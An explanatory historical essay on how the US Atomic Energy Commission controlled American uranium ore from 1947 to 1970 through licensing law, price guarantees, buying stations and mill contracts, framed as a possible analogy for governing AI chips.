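# Legal exclusivity and purchasing power in the Atomic Energy Commission's control of uranium ore, and what they imply for AI chips

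## The uranium market from 1947 to 1970 and what it means to control it

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the United States' atomic programme, including weapons, after the Second World War. From 1947 until 1966 it was the only buyer of uranium from American mills. By the time it stopped buying at the end of 1970, it had paid almost $3 billion for about 349 million pounds of uranium oxide, according to *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982), written for the Department of Energy.

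Economists call any market with one buyer a monopsony. A government may be the only buyer because it has money and nobody else wants the good, or because the law keeps everybody else out. The difference matters when applying lessons from the Commission to AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI systems, because private firms want those chips in very large numbers, while hardly any private firm wanted uranium in 1947.

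### From ore to fissionable material

Uranium oxide (U3O8) makes up a tiny fraction of uranium ore. The ore that the Commission itself bought averaged 0.31 percent, or about six pounds per ton. Mills use physical and chemical processes to extract the oxide as a concentrate called yellowcake. According to AEC figures for 1956 reported in Time magazine, 3 million tons of ore yielded 6,000 tons of concentrate, with 11 pounds of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in each ton. One pound of uranium-235 therefore required roughly 45 tons of ore.

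Uranium concentrate needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. One plant converts it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, which is about 0.7 percent in nature. Power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and weapons need more than 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Front End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Weapons can also be made by running a reactor on uranium and separating out the plutonium that forms in it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* classed both enriched uranium and plutonium as fissionable material, and unenriched uranium as source material.

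Private ownership also stopped at source material. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *Defense-Related Uranium Mines* (2014), counted 4,225 mines that supplied the Commission between 1947 and 1970, over nine tenths of them in Colorado, Utah, Arizona, New Mexico and Wyoming. Private companies and individuals worked them. Even when the Commission's own drillers found ore on federal land, it leased the land to private parties for a royalty. Scott and Heppenstall, in *Legal Aspects of the AEC Domestic Ore Purchase Program* (1958), counted sixteen mills, all private except the Commission's plant at Monticello, Utah. Contractors could operate the plants that made fissionable material, but under the 1946 Act the Commission owned the plants (except small research facilities) and everything the plants produced. Government control of enrichment lasted far longer than the buying programme. The law article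 *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986) describes the federal government as having always been the sole domestic supplier.

The Commission was the single buyer of the mills' output, but most miners did not sell to it, so the phrase "the only buyer of uranium" is slightly loose. It bought about 3.4 million tons of ore, largely at stations in districts that had no mill yet, out of a total that the Department of Energy puts at 75.9 million tons for the whole programme. Private mills bought or mined the remaining 95 percent or so. Until May 1958 every mill's contract obliged it to deliver its entire output to the Commission, up to a yearly maximum that the Commission had agreed to take. Before April 1962 the Commission also required mills to pay miners at least its own published ore prices, so these minimum prices applied even to miners who had no dealings with it.

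### The start in 1947 and the years after

The Commission took over at midnight on 31 December 1946 from the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that had built the first atomic bombs. The District had bought about 10,000 tons of U3O8, most of it from abroad. According to Chenoweth (1997), *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau*, the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo supplied 74 percent, the Eldorado mine in northern Canada 12 percent, and the Colorado Plateau, the high desert where Colorado and Utah meet, 14 percent.

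Even the American share came mostly from mill waste. Mills on the Plateau had worked the same deposits for vanadium, a metal that toughens steel, and had left the uranium in their waste. During the war, plants at Durango and Uravan in Colorado processed this waste into a green sludge. A refinery at Grand Junction removed more vanadium from the sludge, and a plant at Tonawanda, New York, turned the rest into black uranium oxide. The waste was unlikely to sustain a weapons programme indefinitely, and there was little other domestic production. Of the five vanadium mills that had run during the war, only one was still running at the end of 1946, at half capacity, and the Plateau's 15 mines employed 55 men. The Commission's *Statistical Data of the Uranium Industry* (1970) lists known American ore reserves in 1947 as 2,200 tons of U3O8, less than a quarter of what the army had already bought,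 and domestic purchases that year as 67 tons.

By 1960 the Commission was buying 17,637 tons a year from American mills. The main dates, most of them from Albrethsen and McGinley, are these:

- 1 August 1946: the Atomic Energy Act becomes law.
- 28 May 1947: the Commission signs its first contract for concentrate, with the Vanadium Corporation of America, for the output of a mill at Naturita, Colorado.
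- 11 April 1948: it guarantees minimum prices for ore, for ten years in the case of high-grade ore.
- 30 August 1954: Congress replaces the 1946 Act with *Public Law 703* (1954), which keeps the licence for transfers of source material.
- 24 May 1956: the Commission promises to go on buying concentrate until the end of 1966.
- 28 October 1957: it announces that it no longer wants production to expand.
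- 8 May 1958: it permits private sales of ore and concentrate for peaceful uses, under licence.
- 24 November 1958: it narrows the promise of 1956 to ore reserves that companies have already developed.
- 17 November 1962: it offers mills a "stretch-out", under which a mill that postpones some deliveries to 1967 and 1968 can sell the Commission an equal further amount in 1969 and 1970.
- 1966: mills make the first private sales.
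- 31 December 1970: the Commission's purchases end.

Private customers displaced the Commission only gradually. In fiscal 1966 it bought 10,109 tons, or 98 percent of the 10,310 tons the mills produced. By fiscal 1969 its purchases had fallen to 60 percent of output. In those last years the Commission was a dominant buyer, meaning a buyer large enough to move the price while others also buy.

### Why there was only one buyer

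Writers on the period give two explanations, usually in half a sentence and without arguing for either.

Some accounts attribute the government's control of the uranium market to the law. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9*, an excerpt from a sharply critical history of American nuclear power, calls the government "by law, the only buyer" in "a total monopsony". *The U.S. Market for Uranium* (Mason, 2017) calls the Commission "the only legal purchaser" from the end of the war to the mid-1960s. Both describe legal exclusivity, in which the law lets sellers deal only with the government or with those it licenses. The 1946 Act required the Commission's licence for nearly any transfer of uranium once the ore had left the ground, which fits the part about licences better than the phrase "only buyer".

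The best contemporary support for this reading is Judge Madden's (1957) opinion in *Radium Mines, Inc. v. United States*. Radium Mines had contracted to buy some mining claims, expecting to sell the ore to the government. The Commission refused the ore because its lime content was too high for the mills then running in the area, and the company, unable to keep up its payments, lost the claims and sued. It lost the case because the Commission had promised to buy only ore from which it could recover the uranium. But Madden rejected the government's further argument that its published price guarantee was only an invitation to make offers. He reasoned that the government had so restricted private dealings in uranium that nobody could prudently have produced it without an assured government market, and he referred to the government's "monopoly over uranium". The remark carries some weight because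 he was describing the law of his own day, but he made it while deciding a contract dispute, and the opinion does not address whether any private firm would have wanted the ore had it been free to buy.

The rival explanation for the Commission's control is that nobody else was buying uranium. Scott and Heppenstall, writing in the spring of 1958 while private sales were still banned, called the government the producers' "sole market". They gave a commercial reason, that a noticeable private market for atomic fuel might be more than a decade away. Indall (2006), a lawyer for uranium producers, also writes of a "sole customer" and a "sole market" but does not trace that position to a legal bar. On this view, the Commission relied on purchasing power, which is the ability to get goods or terms of sale by offering money but not to forbid other sales, and was lucky that nobody bid against it.

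The sources do not divide neatly into these two camps. Mason's phrase "only legal purchaser" cannot be literally true after May 1958. Indall describes the Commission as the sole customer until 1970, but he also dates the first private sales to 1966. Scott and Heppenstall refer in passing to "a closed market", which sounds more like a legal restriction than a commercial outcome. Albrethsen and McGinley use the word monopsony without giving a cause, but they also mention a "ban on private sales" that the Commission later lifted.

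If the ban had kept private buyers out, some should have appeared once it ended, but none did for about eight years. That favours the view that demand was missing, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a law can remove demand as well as forbid sales. A private firm has little use for concentrate, even if it may freely buy some, when only the government may enrich uranium or own the product. Such a bar on the later uses of a good is downstream closure. Concentrate sales alone cannot show whether downstream closure removed the demand or there was never any.

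### Three senses of control

Whether the Commission "controlled" uranium also depends on what the word means. Control can mean assured supply, where the government gets the quantity it wants; denial, where nobody gets the good without the government's consent; or power over price, where the government's decisions, rather than rival bids, determine what sellers receive. A buyer can have one of these without the others. The 1946 Act includes both assured supply and denial in one sentence, which required the Commission to set its licensing standards so as to secure adequate source material or to prevent uses "inconsistent with the national welfare".

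In a hypothetical metal market, ten mines can each produce one ton a year. The cheapest mine needs $1 a ton to stay open, the next needs $2, and so on up to $10, and all of them receive the same price. The government wants four tons.

Suppose that private firms will buy any amount at $8 and that no law prevents them. The government can assure its supply of four tons by offering a few cents more. But eight mines are open, and the government cannot stop private firms from buying the other four tons. It also cannot lower the price. If it bought two tons instead of four, the price would still be $8.

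If a law now bars anyone else from receiving the metal without a licence, and the government issues none, denial is complete. But if the government then offers $2, only two mines open and it gets half of what it wants. It has to offer $4 to get all four tons, because banning other buyers does not cause more mines to open. Denial also need not give the government power over price. If it licenses enough private firms and lets them bid, the price rises back to $8, even though no ton can move without its consent.

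Finally, suppose the law and the private firms are both gone, so only the government wants the metal. Three tons cost it $3 each, or $9 in total, and four tons cost $4 each, or $16. The fourth ton adds $7 to the bill, so a buyer who cares about the total has a reason to stop at three. This is a monopsonist's textbook power over price, and using it reduces supply. It does nothing to deny the metal to others, since a newcomer who offers $5 a ton next year can buy it.

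American uranium in 1947 was close to the case of the $2 offer. The licensing law let the Commission refuse almost any transfer, but the Commission got only 67 tons from the whole country. Over the next few years, although it had no rival in the market, its average price for concentrate rose from about $7 a pound in fiscal 1948 to over $12 in fiscal 1953, so it was hardly using its monopsony to save money. In the late 1960s the Commission was no longer the only buyer, and mills could sell whatever it was not bound to take, but a private customer still needed a licence to receive the concentrate.

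## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited, licensed and reserved

The Commission's power to refuse almost any transfer of uranium came mostly from section 5(b) of the 1946 Act, which contains seven numbered paragraphs on source material. In those paragraphs the U.S. Congress also instructed the Commission to buy uranium, let it take uranium against the owner's will, and gave it a claim on the uranium in federal land. Congress let the Commission decide whether anyone else could buy uranium, rather than making it the only lawful buyer, so the Commission's rules matter as much as the Act.

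### The transfer licence

Under paragraph 2, nobody could "transfer or deliver, receive possession of or title to, or export" source material without the Commission's licence. Both the seller and the buyer therefore needed permission for a sale.

The licence clause applied only after the material had left the ground, so a prospector needed no licence to look for uranium and a miner needed none to dig it. A miner could also keep a heap of his own ore, because the clause covered receiving possession of ore but not holding it. Nor did the clause cover refining. Congress did forbid private firms to "produce" fissionable material except in a few permitted ways, but section 4 defined the word to exclude refining source material. The clause therefore applied to a mill when it took in ore and when it shipped concentrate, but not to anything it did to the ore in between.

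The clause had two exemptions, and Congress let the Commission set the limits of both. Ore counted as source material only above a concentration that the Commission fixed, and nobody needed a licence for quantities that the Commission considered "unimportant". The National Academies' *The McMahon Act* reprints a stricter wording as the text of the 1946 Act, though that wording probably comes from an earlier version of the bill. It covers ore containing uranium, thorium or beryllium at any concentration, and has no exemption for small quantities.

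The Commission had wide freedom to refuse a licence. Section 5(d)(2) required it to refuse if, in its own opinion, the licence would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Otherwise, paragraph 3 let it set whatever standards it thought necessary for granting, refusing and revoking licences, to secure enough uranium and prevent uses against the national welfare.

When uranium was scarce, the supply aim alone could justify refusing nearly every private applicant. Any ton that went to a private firm would have been a ton less for weapons, so the Commission did not have to find that the applicant was dangerous. By late 1957 the Commission was trying to stop production from growing, so a refusal on grounds of supply would have been much harder to defend, and the same sort of clause could support private sales.

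Congress also gave applicants no right to a licence for source material. Section 5(b) has no instruction like the one in section 7, which covers the uses of atomic energy. Once the Commission had reported to Congress on a use and ninety days had passed, section 7 directed it to issue licences "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants who met certain conditions.

### No clause named an only buyer

Section 4 of the Act makes the Commission the "exclusive owner" of nearly all plants for producing fissionable material. Section 5(b) has no equivalent phrase about buying source material, which suggests that Congress did not intend the Commission to be the only buyer. Paragraph 3 also requires the Commission to set standards for issuing licences as well as for refusing them, which would be odd if Congress had meant private transfers never to happen.

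The rules for fissionable material were much stricter than those for ore. A company could own uranium ore or concentrate and ask permission to sell or export it, but only the Commission could own plutonium or enriched uranium. If a private laboratory lawfully made some with its own money, the Commission owned it immediately and compensated the laboratory. The Commission could let researchers, doctors and licensed users hold fissionable material, but only in amounts too small for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who misused it. Private persons could not import or export fissionable material, or take part in producing it abroad.

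Under these rules the Commission could have ended its own monopsony at any time by licensing a second buyer of concentrate. Congress had outlawed unlicensed transfers, but the Commission itself decided not to permit private sales until May 1958. Mason's description of the Commission as "the only legal purchaser" therefore fits the Commission's policy before that date better than it fits the statute.

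The Commission did have one legal advantage over every rival. The reactor rules printed in the *Twentieth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1956) define a "person" as any individual, company or government agency other than the Commission. If the word had the same meaning in the rules on source material, the Commission could receive uranium without a licence, while a chemical company or even the army needed one. But a mill delivering uranium to the Commission was still a person transferring source material, so on a literal reading it needed permission even to sell to the government.

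### Reports, purchases and requisition

Paragraph 4 let the Commission demand reports on who owned, held, mined, refined or shipped source material. Although the law's main purpose was control, Congress exempted ore still in the ground, unimportant quantities, and quantities whose reporting would "discourage independent prospecting for new deposits".

Congress was similarly cautious in paragraph 6, which let the Commission inspect a deposit without the owner's consent but required it to get consent before exploring one and to pay for any damage.

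Paragraph 5 authorised and directed the Commission to "purchase, take, requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" source material, or land containing it, as far as the Commission thought necessary. Requisitioning goods means taking them by official order, and condemning property means forcing its sale, usually through a court. The owner was entitled to just compensation in either case.

The same paragraph made ordinary buying easier. The Commission could buy without the public advertising that federal law normally required if it certified that doing so was necessary for national security, or showed that advertising was not reasonably practicable. It could make partial and advance payments to suppliers. It could also guarantee a price for all source material delivered to it within a set time, and it used this power for the ore prices it announced in April 1948.

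The Commission is not known to have requisitioned uranium ore or condemned a deposit to get it. It may have done so, but it had good reasons to prefer buying. It could take only ore that had already been mined or deposits that had already been found, and in 1947 the country had little of either. Taking them might also have discouraged prospectors, whom Congress had been careful not to burden with forms, because they would have had less reason to search if they expected to lose their finds to the government.

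It might not have saved much money either. Courts usually measure just compensation by market value, and the only market price for uranium was the one the Commission offered. The threat of using the power may still have influenced negotiations with mine owners, although there is no direct evidence of that.

### Uranium in the public lands

The Act allowed private ownership of source material, but in paragraph 7 Congress reserved to the United States all uranium in the public lands, in whatever concentration, subject to claims that were valid when the Act became law on 1 August 1946. From then on, every deed, lease or permit for public land that might yield uranium had to include this reservation and the government's right to enter the land and mine.

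The public lands stayed open to private uranium miners despite the reservation, because Congress also let people use the land as if there were no reservation. The reservation made a difference only once a miner had dug up enough uranium to need a transfer licence. The uranium then belonged to the Commission, which could demand delivery after somebody had separated it from the ore.

If the Commission asked for delivery, it paid what it considered fair for finding, mining and extracting the uranium, including a profit, but nothing for the uranium's value in the ground. If it did not ask for delivery, the reservation lapsed.

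Suppose that a miner staked a claim on federal land in 1949, and that mining the ore and extracting 100 pounds of oxide from it at a mill cost a total of $600. A private firm offered $1,500 for the oxide, provided the Commission would license the firm. The Commission could take the oxide for $600 plus whatever profit it thought reasonable, regardless of the firm's offer. It had no such right if the claim was staked in 1945 or the ore came from private land. It could still refuse the firm a licence, but to get the uranium it would have to agree a price with the owner or requisition it and pay just compensation.

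This was the closest Congress came to making the Commission the only buyer, and it did not depend on refusing anyone a licence. It gave the Commission the first right to buy much of the uranium that miners produced, at a price the Commission set. But it could not force anyone to mine, and a miner who expected a poor price could leave the ore in the ground.

The Commission does not seem to have used the reservation to pay less. The Library of Congress (2021) describes an April 1948 schedule in which the price on the Colorado Plateau started at $0.30 for ore with 0.10 percent uranium oxide and rose with the grade. The schedule set a separate minimum of $3.50 per pound of oxide for uranium found elsewhere. These prices depended on the ore's grade and origin, not on who had owned the land.

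People and companies that had worked on the atomic bomb project might know from secret surveys where uranium lay, so paragraph 7 barred them from profiting from new claims on the lands they had learned about in this way.

### Did a miner need a licence to sell raw ore?

Whether the legal restriction began at the mine or at the mill depends on the Commission's regulations. If they exempted raw ore, it began at the mill, and anyone could have bought ore from a miner. The Commission issued its first regulations on source material on 20 March 1947, less than three months after taking over from the army. They form Part 40 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Much of what is known about the 1947 version comes from papers by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Commission's licensing work in 1975.

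The 1947 rules exempted uranium at low concentrations. They excluded anything containing less than 0.05 percent source material by weight, according to Travers (1999), *Exemption in 10 CFR Part 40 for Materials Less Than 0.05 Percent*, a memorandum from the NRC's senior staff official to its commissioners. He thinks the Commission chose this figure because weaker material was not a useful source of fissionable material, not for health reasons.

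All the ore the Commission had promised to pay for was above the limit. The lowest grade in the 1948 schedule, 0.10 percent uranium oxide, is equivalent to about 0.085 percent uranium. The ore the Commission itself bought averaged about 0.26 percent uranium, five times the limit. A miner with ore worth selling therefore could not avoid the licence clause by arguing that his ore was below the limit.

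The 1947 rules also required unlicensed people to register with the Commission if they had 10 pounds of "source material ore" or one pound of refined source material, according to NRC's *Licensing Status of Titanium Bearing Ores and Waste Products*. In an NRC legal memorandum, the first limit is instead 10 pounds of source material in ore, which at the average grade is a little under two tons of rock. A working mine would have passed either limit almost at once. The requirement confirms that people could lawfully hold ore without a licence, but it leaves open whether they could sell it.

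A list called Schedule I exempted certain products from registration, including rare earth metals and compounds with no more than 0.25 percent uranium and thorium. It did not exempt ore. When the mining company MolyCorp later argued that the modern form of this exemption covered the raw material entering its plant, the NRC's lawyers said it applied only to the finished products.

Today a miner can sell raw ore within the United States without a licence, because section 40.13(b) of the present rules exempts "unrefined and unprocessed ore", except for export. The exemption ends as soon as anyone processes the ore. In the 1970s, after an inspector found crushed ore outside a uranium mill's fence, the mill's operator argued that ore that had only been crushed was still unprocessed. NRC's *Licensing for Crushing of Uranium Ore per 10 CFR 40.4 (k)* rejects this argument, because any physical or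 chemical change from the condition in which the ore left the earth is processing. It also confirms that the 1954 Act does not authorise the licensing of mining, but does allow licensing at any stage afterwards.

The same exemption may not have existed in the 1940s and 1950s. The present Part 40 dates from 14 January 1961, according to *Domestic Licensing of Source Material* in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code. The NRC now justifies the exemption on health and safety grounds. Processing may change the radiation around the material enough to concern a regulator, and even sorting or otherwise handling raw ore may require a licence if it exposes workers to more radiation. But the health and safety section of the 1946 Act did not mention source material, as Travers points out. In 1947 the Commission would have needed another reason to exempt ore, and the only one in the licence clause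 was that the quantity was "unimportant". Truckloads of payable ore would hardly have counted as unimportant that year, when the whole country produced 67 tons of oxide.

Some further evidence suggests that raw ore was not exempt. The NRC states that it and the Atomic Energy Commission always implemented the statutory exemptions by publishing regulations, so a general exemption for ore should have appeared in Part 40, but none of the NRC's accounts of the 1947 rules mentions one. The Commission's May 1958 announcement on private sales covered ore as well as concentrate, and there would have been little point in permitting ore sales if they had been unrestricted all along.

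Yet miners sold millions of tons of ore to private mills before 1958, so the Commission must have allowed these sales somehow. It may have licensed the mills to receive ore and treated the miners as covered, or given blanket permission for sales within its own programme. Most likely, all ore sales needed permission, which the Commission routinely gave for sales to mills and withheld for sales outside the programme. It remains uncertain whether individual miners ever had to apply for a licence.

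The exemption would have made little difference to a company that wanted uranium as fuel or for research, because the company needed refined uranium, and the licence clause certainly applied to the concentrate that left a mill. It would have mattered to a speculator who wanted to buy raw ore in 1950, stockpile it, and wait for a private market.

### One load from mine to enrichment plant

A ten-ton load of average ore held about 62 pounds of uranium oxide. Before May 1958, it would have needed these permissions on its way through the system:

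| Step | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| A prospector finds the deposit | None, and no duty to report ore still in the ground |
| A miner digs out ten tons | None |
| The ore lies in a heap at the mine | No licence, but the miner has to register as a holder if he has none |
| The miner sells the ore to a private mill | Probably a licence or a general permission, covering both the delivery and the receipt |
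| The mill extracts the oxide | None for the refining itself |
| The mill delivers the concentrate to the Commission | By the letter of the Act, a licence for the mill |
| The mill sells the concentrate to a private firm instead | A licence for each side, which the Commission's ban on private sales ruled out |
| A contractor enriches the uranium | A contract with the Commission, which owns the plant and the product |

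If the ore came from a post-1946 claim on public land, the Commission could also demand the oxide once the mill had extracted it. The mills' contracts with the Commission left them little to sell to a private buyer, even one who could get a licence.

### What the 1954 Act changed

Congress rewrote the law in August 1954, mainly to let private companies build and run reactors. It renamed fissionable material "special nuclear material" and kept it under government ownership. The Commission's 1956 reactor rules, printed in the same U.S. Atomic Energy Commission report, required every licence to leave title to this material with the United States. The Commission could also take the material back from a licensee without notice in cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety.

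The provisions on source material moved to sections 61 to 69 and mostly survived. Section 62 kept the transfer licence and extended it to imports, which the 1946 clause had not mentioned. It also expressly provided for general licences, which give permission to anyone who meets published conditions, without an application. Section 65 kept the reporting rules, with the exception for prospectors. Section 66 kept the power to purchase, take, requisition and condemn, and added a power to acquire rights of entry for exploring land that might contain uranium, so an owner's refusal no longer had to prevent exploration. Section 67 let the Commission lease federal land for uranium mining.

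Section 69 kept the ban on licences inimical to defence and extended it to those inimical to public health and safety. Travers treats this new responsibility for health as a real change in the purpose of the licensing system, though the Commission left the 0.05 percent limit unchanged.

The largest change was that Congress dropped the reservation of uranium in public lands. Section 68 let people whose deeds or leases contained the reservation apply for new ones without it. The section also confirmed existing mining claims that rested on a discovery of uranium. Some lawyers had evidently doubted whether anyone could stake a valid claim to a mineral the government had reserved for itself. Congress kept the bar on profiting from secret information about deposits.

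The Commission then lost its priority right to uranium from new claims on public land. It could now control private owners only through the licence clause and requisition, and there is no sign that it used requisition. The change brought in no private buyers, but this is weak evidence about demand, because private sales remained banned for nearly four more years.

The Commission was slow to update its rules to fit the new Act. By early 1956 it had reissued the regulations on reactors and radioactive by-products, but it did not revise its definition of source material until 1961. The 1947 definition was still in force when the Commission permitted private sales in May 1958.

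## What the Commission's money did that the law could not

The Commission could stop a sale by refusing a licence, and it could requisition ore already found, but neither power could make anyone prospect. The licensing requirement probably made prospecting less attractive, because it left the Commission as the only possible buyer, and the Commission had not yet announced what it would pay for ore.

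Congress had also authorised the Commission to guarantee prices, and from April 1948 it used that authority to give people a reason to look.

### The six circulars

The Commission published its terms in numbered notices called Domestic Uranium Program Circulars. Albrethsen and McGinley list six:

| Circular | Date | Terms | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 April 1948 | Minimum price for ore with at least 10 percent oxide: $3.50 per recoverable pound, less refining costs | April 1958 |
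| 2 | 11 April 1948 | $10,000 bonus for 20 tons of ore with at least 20 percent oxide from a new deposit | April 1958 |
| 3 | 11 April 1948 | Minimum prices for Colorado Plateau ore delivered to Monticello, Utah, including 31 cents a pound for vanadium oxide | Merged into Circular 5 |
| 4 | 1 June 1948 | Allowances for hauling ore and developing mines | Merged into Circular 5 |
| 5 | 1 February 1949 | Circulars 3 and 4 combined, at higher prices | March 1962 |
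| 6 | 29 June 1951 | Bonus on a mine's first production | March 1960 |

Circular 1's generous-sounding offer covered almost nothing that American miners could find. The Commission had written it for pitchblende, the rich ore of the Congo and Canada. Scott and Heppenstall point out that its minimum grade was a hundred times the minimum on the Plateau, and that nobody was known to have found ore that good. They suspect that the Commission set the minimum that high on purpose. Prospectors knew no more than the Commission did about what lay outside the Plateau, so the offer could still send them out to look, while the Commission stayed free to negotiate a price for any ordinary ore they found. In practice, it paid Circular 5 prices for the uranium in nearly all later discoveries, but under separate contracts.

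The $10,000 bonus was even harder to earn, since it required ore with 20 percent oxide, about 65 times as rich as the ore the Commission usually bought. Scott and Heppenstall wrote in the spring of 1958 that nobody had claimed the bonus, but Albrethsen and McGinley record one payment before it expired that April. The later account is probably right, because it drew on the Commission's own records, while Scott and Heppenstall relied for ore grades on a magazine article from October 1955 and could easily have missed a later payment. Either way, the bonus can have had little effect except as publicity.

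### What a miner received for one ton

Circular 5 accounted for most of what the Commission's money achieved. Under the circular's original schedule, the Commission paid 50 cents for each pound of oxide in ore with 0.10 percent oxide. The rate rose with the grade to $2.00 a pound at 0.20 percent and above. The Commission also paid extra for rich ore, vanadium, development and haulage.

Suppose a miner delivered one ton of ore from a mine 40 miles from the buying station. The ore contained 30 pounds of vanadium oxide and 6.2 pounds of uranium oxide, or 0.31 percent, the average grade the Commission bought.

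| Item | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium oxide | 6.2 pounds at $2.00 | $12.40 |
| Premium on each pound above four | 2.2 pounds at $0.25 | $0.55 |
| Development allowance | 6.2 pounds at $0.50 | $3.10 |
| Vanadium oxide | 30 pounds at $0.31 | $9.30 |
| Haulage | 40 miles at $0.06 | $2.40 |
| Total | | $27.75 |

A third of the money was for vanadium, which the Commission did not need. The miner had to spend the development allowance on exploring or developing his property, so part of what the Commission paid for ore went toward finding more.

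The schedule strongly favoured better ore. A ton with 0.10 percent oxide contained two pounds of oxide and earned $2.00 for its uranium, including the development allowance. The ton in the table contained about three times as much oxide but earned eight times as much on the same basis, $16.05. This was probably because a mill has to crush and treat the whole ton however little uranium it contains. The Commission paid nothing for ore below 0.10 percent, and kept the ore to cover the cost of weighing and testing it.

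In March 1951 the Commission revised Circular 5 and raised the premium on each pound above four from 25 cents to 75 cents. Circular 6 was worth much more to a new mine. It added $1.50 to $3.50 a pound, depending on the grade, for the first 10,000 pounds of oxide from a property. The ton in the table would have earned another $21.70, and the mine could have collected $35,000 in bonuses on roughly its first 1,600 tons. Scott and Heppenstall call this a more realistic bonus than the $10,000 offer, because a miner could earn it with ore that existed.

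### Buying stations, roads and mills

A price guarantee was of little use to a miner with no mill within reach. A company would not build a mill until it knew the district had enough ore, and miners had little reason to develop that ore until they had somewhere to sell it. The Commission broke this deadlock by opening ore-buying stations in new districts. It stockpiled the ore it bought until a private company built a mill, then closed the station and sold the stockpile to the mill. According to Albrethsen and McGinley, it ran stations at eleven places in Utah, New Mexico, Arizona, Wyoming and South Dakota, and made temporary arrangements with mills or its buying agent at several others.

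The Commission also reduced the risk for mill owners. It usually signed a contract before a mill was built, and the contract ran for at least five years so that the company could recover its building costs. When Texas-Zinc Minerals was building a mill at Mexican Hat, Utah, in 1957, the Commission even advanced the company up to $1.5 million to buy ore before the mill opened. It took a mortgage on the ore as security and recovered the money by deducting it from its payments for later deliveries.

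The Commission's other spending made prospecting cheaper. The Commission and the U.S. Geological Survey sent several hundred geologists into the field and published what they found. The Commission tested ore samples for free, and between 1951 and 1958 it worked with other agencies to improve more than 1,200 miles of road to mines and mills.

The Commission even bought vanadium, which it did not want, so that unsold stocks would not limit uranium production. The first known uranium reserves of any size also contained vanadium, so a mill that processed more uranium produced more vanadium too, and the commercial market could not always absorb it. The Commission agreed to buy the surplus at about 98 cents a pound and had taken 28.6 million pounds from six mills by 1959. The government eventually sold all of it for slightly more than it had paid.

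The Commission could have done all this without the power to forbid anything. Congress had to authorise the spending, but a government with no licensing law could have offered the same prices, loans and roads.

### What the spending produced

The Commission's purchases of concentrate peaked at 17,646 tons in fiscal 1961, more than 260 times the country's output in 1947. The Commission paid an average of $8.54 a pound over the whole programme. Known reserves grew from about one million tons of ore in 1948 to 27 million in 1955 and nearly 89 million in 1959. Private companies and prospectors found most of this ore. A trial commissioner in a later lawsuit, *Gay v. United States*, attributed about one million tons to early government discoveries and about eighty million to private industry, although the private searchers often used government maps and surveys.

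Growth after 1948 does not prove that the prices caused it, because the uranium boom was also well publicized and geologists were learning where to look. Producers' behavior as the guarantee approached its end is better evidence of the prices' effect.

In the mid-1950s the Commission had promised to buy uranium only until March 1962. Scott and Heppenstall report that mining companies planned to exhaust their reserves by that date. They flooded the mills with ore. The deadline also threatened to reduce exploration, since a deposit found in 1960 might have been worthless two years later. Companies changed their plans because the promise to buy was due to expire, even though the licensing law was not. The Commission evidently saw the danger, and in May 1956 it extended its guarantee to the end of 1966, explaining that exploration needed a continuing government market.

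The extension may have brought in more uranium than the Commission wanted. Companies soon found large deposits in Wyoming, and a field near Grants, New Mexico, turned out to hold about half of the country's reserves. These discoveries came too quickly for the extension to be the only cause. But they left the Commission with an essentially unlimited commitment to buy at $8 a pound, and it spent the following years trying to limit how much uranium it would have to buy.

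### Did the Commission hold prices down?

In its early years the Commission wanted all the uranium it could get, so it did not restrict its purchases to keep prices low. Its average cost per pound of oxide in concentrate peaked at $12.35 in fiscal 1953.

The average price then fell from $11.60 in fiscal 1956 to $10.50 in 1957, according to figures that Scott and Heppenstall cite. They attribute the steady decline to more efficient milling. From April 1962 the Commission paid a flat $8 in most cases. The average in fiscal 1971, when the programme ended, was $5.54.

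Before 1962 the Commission negotiated a separate price with each mill, so these averages do not show that it gave up its bargaining power. It started from the cost of the mill's ore at Circular 5 prices and added estimated milling costs, an allowance for the cost of the plant, processing losses and a profit. The mills' average prices over their contracts as a whole ranged from $7.49 to $15.01.

A buyer who can pay each seller only what that seller needs has much less reason to restrict its purchases. In the hypothetical market with ten mines, four tons cost the government $16 when every mine received the same $4. If it could pay each mine only what that mine needed, the four tons would cost $1, $2, $3 and $4, for a total of $10. The fourth ton would add $4 to the bill instead of $7. The Commission could therefore have bargained hard with every mill and still bought all the uranium it wanted.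 A rising average might only mean that it was adding mills with higher costs. Judging how hard it bargained would require knowing how much profit it allowed each mill, which the averages do not show.

Once uranium was plentiful, the Commission started to economise. In 1957 and 1958 it stopped reimbursing many mills for vanadium. In August 1958, after studying Texas-Zinc's mill costs again, it renegotiated the company's price from $8.15 to $7.95 a pound. But mostly it reduced the quantity of uranium it would buy. It kept the $8 price it had announced in 1956 but, from November 1958, refused to apply it to newly developed ore.

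The Commission paid its lowest prices at the end, in 1969 and 1970. It offered mills in the stretch-out 85 percent of their average production cost plus $1.60 a pound, up to a maximum of $6.70, for concentrate from their own mines. A mill with costs of $5.00 a pound received $5.85, and a mill with costs of $7.00 received $6.70 and lost 30 cents on every pound. By then the Commission was no longer the only buyer, and the companies had agreed to the formula years earlier in exchange for a longer government market, so these prices are weaker evidence of a buyer pressing its advantage than they appear.

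### Exclusivity by contract

The Commission also bought something close to legal exclusivity through mill contracts that entitled it to the mills' whole output. If Congress had repealed the licensing law in 1955, the mills would still have owed the Commission their uranium. So when the Commission permitted private sales in 1958, it also had to say that it would consider releasing uranium from existing contracts.

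These contracts bound only the companies that signed them, so a chemical firm could have financed its own mine and mill and sold nothing to the Commission. The licence covered this case, since the mill would have needed permission to ship its concentrate to the firm. The contracts' limited reach mattered little while no such firm existed. But if private demand had been strong, companies might have refused to commit their whole output to the Commission, or demanded a much higher price for doing so.

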